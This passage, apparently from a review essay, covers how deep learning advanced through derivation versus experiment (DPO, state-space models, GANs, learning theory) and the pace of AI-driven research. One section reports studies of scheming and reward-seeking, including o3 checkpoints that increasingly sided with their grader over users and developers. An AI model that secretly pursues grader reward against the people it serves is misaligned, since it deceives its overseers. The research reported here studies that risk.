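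probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the sigmoid. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its objective was

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model π_ref is the language model before this stage, and the distance is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model π's answers. Without this penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

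Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single ordinary loss can replace both stages. They started from a known solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so r − β log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer to a prompt. Rearranging gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, then β = 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. A weaker penalty, β = 0.5, gives 88% and 12%.

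This formula isn't directly usable, because Z(x) is a total over all possible answers. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

People's preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other one, the loss is

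−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Training starts with π equal to π_ref, where the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving the other's lowers the loss to 0.626. Developers can minimize the loss by gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or newly generated answers.

The method, usually called DPO, did at least as well as reinforcement learning in tests on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler code and more stable training. The derivation deserves most of the credit, because it produced a loss that gives a pair of answers more influence on training when the model ranks them wrongly. Someone could have guessed without the derivation that training should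 raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones, but Rafailov and colleagues found that doing this without the weighting made the model degenerate.

The derivation of DPO assumes that preferences follow the sigmoid formula. In practice, the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two terms. Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024 after finding that it worked better than reinforcement learning and needed less compute, but it added a term to the loss to keep preferred answers from becoming less likely.

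Developers now usually prefer reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The model can make many new attempts and learn from those that succeed, as DeepSeek's R1 did in 2025, whereas basic DPO learns only from answers collected beforehand. Developers can also combine the two methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, an open model released in late 2025, first with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

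### State-space models

A recurrent network has to summarize everything it has read in a fixed list of N numbers. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, asked which N numbers would be best. They treated the input so far as a curve f and looked for the polynomial with N coefficients that fits its whole history most closely. Differentiating the best coefficients c with respect to time t gives a simple rule for updating them:

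dc/dt = −(1/t)Ac + (1/t)Bf

Here A is a fixed N-by-N matrix and B is a fixed list of N numbers, and the derivation determines both. With N = 1, the best constant fit is the average, and the rule for separate inputs becomes

new c = (1 − 1/k) × old c + (1/k) × (input k)

For inputs of 2, 4 and 9, c is the running average, which goes from 2 to 3 to 5. A second coefficient records whether the input has tended to rise or fall, and further coefficients add finer detail.

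A state-space model uses an equation of the same kind, x′ = Ax + Bu, as a layer in a network, where u is the input and x the memory. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) reports that replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix had raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, but the computation was very slow. The usual shortcut is to rewrite the matrix in diagonal form, so that each of the N numbers in the memory evolves separately. For the HiPPO matrix, this involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), too large for accurate arithmetic when N is in the hundreds. Gu, Goel and Ré split the matrix into a part that can be diagonalized accurately and a simple correction, which made their model, S4, up to 30 times faster than its predecessor. S4 scored 88% on Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,384 pixels on which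 every earlier model had done no better than guessing.

S4 had already departed from the theory by dropping the factor 1/t, a case the original derivation doesn't cover. Researchers then found that much of the rest of the theory was unnecessary. *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (2022) proved that, under mild assumptions, diagonal matrices can do everything general ones can. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) tested S4's components one by one and produced a simpler diagonal model. One of its recommended starting points, as *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) describes, is just a set of evenly spaced frequencies, −½ + iπn.

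In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) started with an ordinary recurrent network and changed it step by step until it performed about as well as S4. Removing the activation function from the recurrence helped, although many people had thought the function essential. They then made the recurrent matrix diagonal and drew its entries at random, with sizes close to but below 1. An entry of 0.999 keeps less than a ten-millionth of a signal after 16,384 steps, while 0.9999 keeps 19%. Entries this close to 1 also let the values in the network's memory grow too large, so they calculated how much to scale down the inputs. The final network averaged 86.3% accuracy over six long-sequence tasks, compared with 86.5% for S4, though it was about 2 points behind on Path-X.

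So the polynomials weren't necessary, though they led researchers to a type of model that few others were trying. The calculation that replaced them tracks the size of a signal over many steps and resembles the one behind the 2015 rule for initial weights.

State-space models were still weaker than transformers on text. Albert Gu and Tri Dao addressed this in *Mamba* (2023) by letting the update depend on the current token, so the model can store a name and ignore a filler word. Mamba-2 then reduced the matrix A to a single number for each head. Mamba-2 layers now appear mostly in hybrids with attention, because a fixed-size memory takes little computation on long texts but can't keep every detail, while attention can look details up. Falcon-H1 (2025) runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in each layer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron-H, also from 2025, has 24 Mamba-2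 layers and only four attention layers. The recurrent layers in Kimi K3 serve the same purpose.

### Wasserstein GANs

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, in which one generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training was often unstable, and in 2017 Martin Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Léon Bottou proposed an explanation and a remedy.

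Suppose every real example is the number 0 and the generator always outputs θ. In the original theory, a perfectly trained second network makes the generator minimize a distance that equals log 2 for every θ other than 0. Its slope is zero, so the generator can't tell which way to move. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is |θ|, which always slopes towards the answer. It also equals

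the maximum over f of [average f(real) − average f(generated)]

where f may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. A Wasserstein GAN trains its second network to play the part of f.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared several types of GAN, including Wasserstein GANs, after tuning each extensively. Most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the 2014 paper that introduced GANs. For that version, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had departed from theory by replacing the generator's derived loss with one that gave stronger gradients early in training. Lucic and colleagues suggested that more compute and tuning could explain many of the reported improvements.

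In 2021 Jan Stanczuk and colleagues argued that Wasserstein GANs succeed because they fail to approximate the Wasserstein distance. According to them, the second network estimates the distance badly, and better estimates lead to worse images. The distance usually compares images pixel by pixel, so it can favour a blurry average over a sharp picture that is slightly out of place.

### From derivation to final design

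In both Wasserstein GANs and diffusion models, the quantity in the theory didn't match what people wanted from an image. Ho and colleagues fixed this for diffusion models by removing a weighting term from the training objective, and the resulting model was much better than its predecessors. The GAN comparison found no such advantage for Wasserstein GANs. In the successful cases, mathematics led researchers to a design they probably would not have reached by tuning alone, and they used experiments to decide which parts of it to keep.

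## Why has trial and error outrun derivation, and will that last?

Diffusion models and μP began as derivations, but experiments produced most of the transformer, the filtering of training data and the balance between model size and data. Researchers give several reasons for this. Some are permanent features of the problem, and others may already be weakening.

### Data without equations

A theorem about learning needs an assumption about the data, and nobody has a good assumption for photographs or text. As an illustration, Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a formula that tells dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. People invented deep learning because such formulas are hard to write.

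Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Suppose every input is a string of 10 bits, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no label for 1,000 of them. The other 24 labels can form about 17 million patterns. If all of these are equally likely, every learning method gets 12 of the 24 right on average. This is an example of the no-free-lunch theorem. Networks do better than chance on real data because it has structure that they tend to pick up, but theorists can describe only fragments of that structure, such as the way word frequencies fall with rank.

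Cagnetta and colleagues' work on scaling laws supports this explanation, since they could predict an exponent only after measuring the statistics of a particular set of texts. But data can't be the whole problem. Simon and colleagues also list as open questions why curvature rises during training and why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on language models.

### Worst cases and informal goals

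A guarantee has to hold in every case its assumptions allow, so when the assumptions are weak, rare cases can determine the result. Adam fails on certain repeating sequences of gradients, for example, but engineers seldom meet them. The theory of wide networks describes what typical random weights do, and it gave engineers usable advice, while the worst-case generalization bounds mostly didn't. This explanation is probably the best supported of those offered. AdaGrad is an exception, because its inventors designed it from a worst-case regret bound. So a worst-case analysis can suggest a good method even when it predicts little about how well the method will work.

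Another difficulty is that "useful behaviour" has no formal definition. Developers train on stand-ins, such as the loss on the next token or people's choices between two answers, and only experiments can show how well a stand-in matches what people want. This explains why the best images came from dropping the weights in the derived diffusion loss, but not why nobody could derive the exponents in scaling laws, since the loss on the next token is exactly defined.

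### Cheap experiments

Experiments on neural networks are also unusually easy. A researcher can record every weight and gradient, change one thing and run the experiment again, often within hours. Simon and colleagues note that much of the last decade's progress came from organizing this work around shared benchmarks. Easy experiments also help theorists, who can check an assumption before spending months working out its consequences.

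Many easily obtained results don't necessarily add up to knowledge, though. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, asks why people still train with variants of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm about ten years old. He answers that better algorithms may well exist, but the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms from their benchmark scores. Nobody cares about Atari games for their own sake, so reporting a higher score on them amounts to an implicit prediction that the method will also help on some other, unspecified problem. The optimizers that seemed twice as fast as AdamW until someone tuned AdamW properly are a similar case.

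Academic incentives may also matter, because they may have influenced which theorems people chose to prove. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simple insights. These incentives explain less about companies, which don't need a reviewer's approval to use a theorem that saves them money.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. One of his examples was batch normalization, a widely used method whose success was usually explained by a reduction in internal covariate shift. He asked for evidence that it reduced that shift, and he wanted more experiments that were simple and aimed at explanation.

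Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples included the telescope and optics, the steam engine and thermodynamics, and the airplane and aerodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only after it becomes important in practice.

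Rahimi turned out to be right about batch normalization. Within a year, Santurkar and colleagues found that the standard explanation for why it worked failed. But engineers lost little by believing that explanation, because the method worked anyway, which is roughly what LeCun would have expected.

LeCun's history is accurate but selective. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when Sadi Carnot analysed them in 1824. But James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, and Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

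The analogy also has a second half, which is what theory did once it arrived. In modern terms, Carnot's result is that no heat engine can turn more than this share of its heat into work:

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%, however good the valves and pistons are. With steam at 550 °C it is 62%. Engineers therefore knew how much they could still improve an engine and that hotter steam would raise the limit. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal, and had to abandon much of the plan before the engine ran well. Aerodynamics likewise led to better aircraft, and Simon and colleagues add that it helped explain how birds fly.

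Deep learning has nothing comparable to Carnot's limit. The nearest thing is the unavoidable part of the loss in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. They found it by fitting a curve, and it doesn't limit how little compute a better method could use to approach that loss. Nobody knows whether current training methods are close to the best possible or use a thousand times more compute than necessary. If the analogy with steam holds, the most valuable theory may be still to come, but the analogy can't be used to predict when.

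### Did the taste for guarantees delay neural networks?

LeCun also made the more serious charge that the attitude behind Rahimi's speech had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate provably reaches the lowest value of a convex loss, because such a loss has no poor local minima, but a neural network's loss isn't convex. Researchers therefore turned to methods with guarantees, which LeCun compared to searching for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

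This view has some merit. Rumelhart and colleagues reported in 1986 that local minima rarely did much harm, but many people discounted the evidence, even though the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a method fails.

But LeCun had worked on neural networks throughout those years, so he is not a neutral witness, and the field had other reasons to lose interest. Support vector machines, the best-known convex alternative, did well on the small datasets of the time and were easier to train. The image network that revived the subject in 2012 was trained on more than a million labelled photographs using graphics chips, and nobody had the photographs or suitable chips in the late 1990s. It also used ReLU, which researchers could have adopted much sooner if more of them had been studying neural networks. The preference for guarantees probably delayed the field by some years, but fewer than ten.

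### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues accept that theory plays little role in daily practice but argue that this will change. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that resembles physics and predicts the average behaviour of training without providing worst-case guarantees. They offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging.

The first is that some simplified networks have exact solutions. Take a network with two layers and no activation functions, whose output is w₁w₂x, and suppose the correct output is sx. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, the product u = w₁w₂ grows at the rate

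2u(s − u)

Because u is a factor in its own rate of growth, learning starts slowly and then accelerates. Starting from u = 0.001, a strong pattern with s = 10 is half learned after 0.46 units of training time. A separate weak pattern with s = 1 is then only about 0.25% learned, and it takes 3.45 units to get halfway. A single layer would learn at the rate s − u and get halfway through both patterns at the same time. Depth therefore makes a network learn patterns one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

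The second line of evidence is that networks become simpler to analyse as their width or depth approaches infinity. The third is that measurements of training often follow simple laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability. Another such law is that, late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for every picture in a category, and the outputs for different categories end up evenly spaced. The fourth line of evidence is progress on hyperparameters, including μP.

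Finally, very different networks behave alike. Diffusion models with different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models, though Simon and colleagues note that this depends on how similarity is measured. These regularities are encouraging because they give theorists something to explain, but most remain unexplained.

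They answer sceptics who complain that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that deep learning's practical success is recent and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is reasonable, but it would be equally true of a field that was going to fail. They have a better answer to the objection that language models are too complicated. They argue that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, as μP and Muon both illustrate. They tell those who care only about a model's behaviour that the subject needs a physics, a biology and a psychology, and that learning mechanics is the physics.

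### Chan's review and second thoughts

In *Quick Paper Review*, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2026) was more persuaded by the paper's case that some theory would exist than by its case that the theory would be useful. Chan thought most of this research explains results that people already know. μP was the notable exception, but Chan thought even that could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. Engineers had told Chan that academic theory of this kind hadn't helped them with language models.

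Those conversations are useful evidence, but they can't cover the whole industry. The developers of Falcon-H1 used a version of μP, and several of the largest open models were trained with Muon, which Simon and colleagues also count as a success for theory. Working out a toy model is theory too, so μP still counts in theory's favor even though a toy model is enough to derive it. But this does suggest that the heavier mathematics may not have been necessary.

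Chan gave another example in the discussion below the review. Toy models of how a network can store more concepts than it has units led to sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. According to Chan, at least one leading lab uses them in production, although the mathematics is much simpler than the proofs behind μP.

One commenter argued that if such sophisticated theory still can't explain language models, the complexity must lie in the data, and theorists should study that. Chan replied that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners as much as to data, since a rock won't generalize no matter what dataset it is given. Chan also asked why anyone should expect a useful theory of data to exist.

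A few days later Chan partly recanted. Chan had regarded μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but learned from further reading that it grew out of several years of work, some of it at Google Brain, on how signals travel through random networks. At least one tradition of theory, then, had built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. Chan still thought that nobody was close to explaining why large networks generalize or which features they will learn.

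### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, approaches generalization from another direction. It begins by asking how many settings of the weights give nearly the lowest loss. Compare two losses, each with two weights between −1 and 1:

L₁ = w₁² + w₂² and L₂ = (w₁w₂)²

The weights that bring L₁ below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. For L₂ they form a cross along both axes, because if one weight is near zero the other hardly matters. The cross has an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times larger. For small thresholds ε, these areas scale roughly as ε^λ, where λ is 1 for L₁ and ½ for L₂. In Watanabe's theory, λ is called the learning coefficient and measures a model's complexity.

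He proved that, under suitable assumptions, the expected excess error after n examples is about λ/n for a Bayesian learner, which averages over all possible weights according to how well they fit the data. The classical formula has half the number of parameters in place of λ. A network with a billion parameters can therefore generalize like a much smaller model if its λ is small. This makes precise the idea that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights.

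However, engineers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian averaging. The theory's supporters expect the two to be closely related, but nobody has proved this in general. The theory also explains why a network would favor some solutions, but not why those solutions suit real data. It does show that a large parameter count is no reason to expect poor generalization, which would have been useful to know in the 1990s. Simon and colleagues see the theory's followers as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

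### Which puzzles are worth solving?

Theorists may also have spent too much time on curiosities. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) examines three popular puzzles: double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a small one that would do just as well if trained alone. The papers that introduced the three puzzles had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025.

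Double descent, grokking and lottery tickets don't matter much in practice. Scaling studies of language models generally show no double descent. Researchers have seen grokking mainly on small artificial datasets, and their attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. The original way to find a lottery ticket was to train the full network first, which defeats the purpose of finding a smaller network to train, and nobody has found a practical way round this. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, has said he doesn't think people should be working on it as a research area.

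Jeffares and van der Schaar still want theorists to use such puzzles as hard tests for broad theories, and to prefer explanations that apply beyond the puzzle. Research on grokking, for example, exposed a numerical weakness in the softmax function and led to a more stable version. They also want researchers to register their predictions before running experiments.

This is sensible advice, though it is hard to foresee what will be useful. Score matching, for example, was about fifteen years old before it helped produce good image generators.

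### When a run costs too much to repeat

Trial and error works less well for the largest training runs because they are so expensive. A developer can compare hundreds of small models but may get only one attempt at the largest, so methods for predicting a large run's results from small runs become more valuable.

The prediction doesn't have to come from theory, however. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026), Yuchen and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes the weights of 13 language models, using 10 algorithms. They found by measurement that the main part of the change grew in nearly a straight line, so they could estimate the final weights from a short early stretch of training. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

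Expensive runs may therefore increase demand for fitted laws more than for derivations. A derivation is most useful when the next run falls outside the range of past measurements, or when, as with layer-by-layer learning rates, nobody would have known what to measure without it. Small experiments will stay cheap, so researchers will probably keep choosing between rival designs by trial and error. Theory has a better chance of playing a larger role in scaling from small models to large ones.

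### Predicting what reinforcement learning will teach

Safety is another reason to want predictions of a model's behaviour before training it. *Apollo Update May 2026* says that testing AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) is now Apollo Research's second priority. Tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, and a developer would rather predict that a powerful model will scheme than find out by trial and error.

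In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Four of the seven authors work at Apollo, and the others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The leading labs are thus putting some effort into this kind of theory, but the wider research agenda belongs only to Apollo.

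*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Leaving out changes in the trait as it is passed on, the equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 20% of a model's answers have some trait, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.8 while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.56, and the covariance between having the trait and reward is 0.048. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises by 0.048/0.56, or 8.6 percentage points. This happens even if the trait only occurs alongside whatever causes the higher reward.

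The experimenters trained a language model on school mathematics problems and followed three internal features. At the start, one feature correlated positively with reward, one correlated negatively, and one had no clear correlation. The Price equation accurately accounted for how the features changed, but it is close to bookkeeping once someone has measured the covariance at each step. For forecasting, the starting correlation matters more, and it indicated the direction of change but not its size.

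*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model from the same line of research, makes a bolder prediction. It separates answers in which the model being trained reasons about how to get a high reward from answers in which it simply does the task. A trick that works in one of 100 training environments is reinforced only there, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking, if the habit carries over well between environments. The toy model assumes, among other things, that getting better at the task does not improve reward-seeking answers, which its author considers unrealistic. The hope is that most details of training will not matter and that a few measurable quantities will determine the outcome.

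Evidence from real training is mixed so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models were trained very differently, so both results may be correct. A good theory would identify which difference mattered, and outsiders could check the answer because Olmo's developers have published its checkpoints and documented its training.

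## What limits the pace of AI research now?

Because experiments have settled most design questions in deep learning, progress depends on how quickly a laboratory can think of something to try, test it and learn from the result. Researchers disagree about which of these steps slows them most. If running experiments takes most of the time, doing the mathematics faster would save little time overall.

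### The research cycle

Suppose a researcher at a leading laboratory thinks a change to the optimizer would speed up training. An AI agent now usually writes the code. The researcher tries the change on small models, drops it if the loss doesn't improve, and otherwise repeats the test on larger ones. The team then has to work out whether the change itself helped or whether, say, the old version was badly tuned. Finally, someone decides whether to use it in the next big training run, where a mistake could waste a lot of compute.

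| Step | People | Compute | Formal mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | choose the problem and approach | little | sometimes, as with Muon |
| Code | give instructions and review; AI writes most of it | some, to run the AI | rarely |
| Small runs | choose what to compare | moderate | rarely |
| Larger runs | watch for failures | a lot | sometimes, as with μP |
| Interpretation | judge what caused the result | little | mostly statistics |
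| Decision to scale | weigh the benefit against the cost | little until the run starts | mostly fitted scaling laws |

Most AI research compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training runs of its models, and the other 90% on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model.

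### What researchers expected from unlimited labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, the copies had their own compute, and the compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

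Most of the five said the main constraint would be the time that experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for compute. These were their estimates for AI progress as a whole:

| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take instead | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5× to 3× |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
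| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10× at first, about 3× over the longer period |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3× at first, 5× to 10× over the longer period |

Even the most optimistic of the five researchers expected 900 times as much thinking to produce only 20 times as much progress. But the sample was small, and the interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect AI to advance fairly quickly. The five were also guessing about a situation nobody had experienced, a year before coding agents became widely useful.

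The researchers disagreed most about how much more a laboratory could learn from the same compute. The third thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project tenfold, while the first thought it would help by 5%. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so cheap labour would allow many more of them, but they are useful only if their results carry over to large models. One researcher pointed out that training on human preferences might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. The evidence that some algorithmic gains grow with scale is another reason for caution about small experiments.

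Estimates of the gain from choosing experiments better varied similarly, from 10 to 15% up to fivefold. An optimist argued that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI that picked more of those would help a lot. A sceptic replied that good researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. The optimizer comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW support the optimist's view, since more careful thought could have prevented them.

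### Can labour replace compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort that a company gets from compute K and labour L. With equal weights on the two, it is

effort = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

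When K = L = 1, effort is 1. Multiplying labour by 900 while holding K fixed raises effort to about 240 if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, effort rises to just under 2, and no amount of extra labour can take it past 2. The case for very fast progress without more compute therefore depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024 compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that could easily replace labour with compute should have shifted strongly towards compute. Their 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek gave σ = 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily.

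In a second version, they replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because an informative experiment may need more compute as the best models grow. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had devoted a larger share of their spending to compute. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

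So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments matter. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite looks very different. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

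Newer work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. More cheaply, laboratories could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over research tasks from people, but does not account for a possible shortage of compute for experiments.

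AI labour also needs compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very small, but OpenAI evidently thought some of its chips were more useful running coding agents than running more experiments. That is at least weak evidence that a shortage of labour was still limiting research.

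### What AI systems do in research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length rose from about an hour and a half for one of the company's models in March 2025 to 12 hours for another a year later, doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

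Models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

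Laboratories report a similar divide. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code in May 2026. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small network. The best model in April 2026 reached a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In an AI safety project, Claude agents designed all the experiments and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

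Anthropic also tested models' judgement by asking them what to do next at points in real, past research sessions. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. The best model won 64% of the time, the result that attracts more attention, but this was at moments selected because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At moments where the researcher had chosen well, it won only about 20% of the time.

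By mid-August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents also fail at many research tasks. Without help, they completed 46% of those lasting two to four hours, Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

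### How much faster is research going?

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic believes the real gain is smaller than either figure.

METR estimated that, by October 2026, Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the increase in code output, partly because measures of output are exaggerated and partly because some work hasn't sped up. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck and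 that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. Even if that is right, slow steps could still reduce the benefit of faster ones. Outsiders can't check Mowshowitz's reading because Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. METR also discloses, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

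Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the acceleration could sustain itself with no more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They assume that 15% more research effort eventually yields about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year in the past. That gain in efficiency adds about one point to the index. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each new point raised research effort by at least 15%.

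Anthropic's best public model in mid-2026 scored 16 points higher than its model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. If AI had raised research effort fourfold since then, each point would have raised it by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research was below the threshold on average over that period, but they expect each point to add more as models improve. Their estimate predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

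### Amdahl's law

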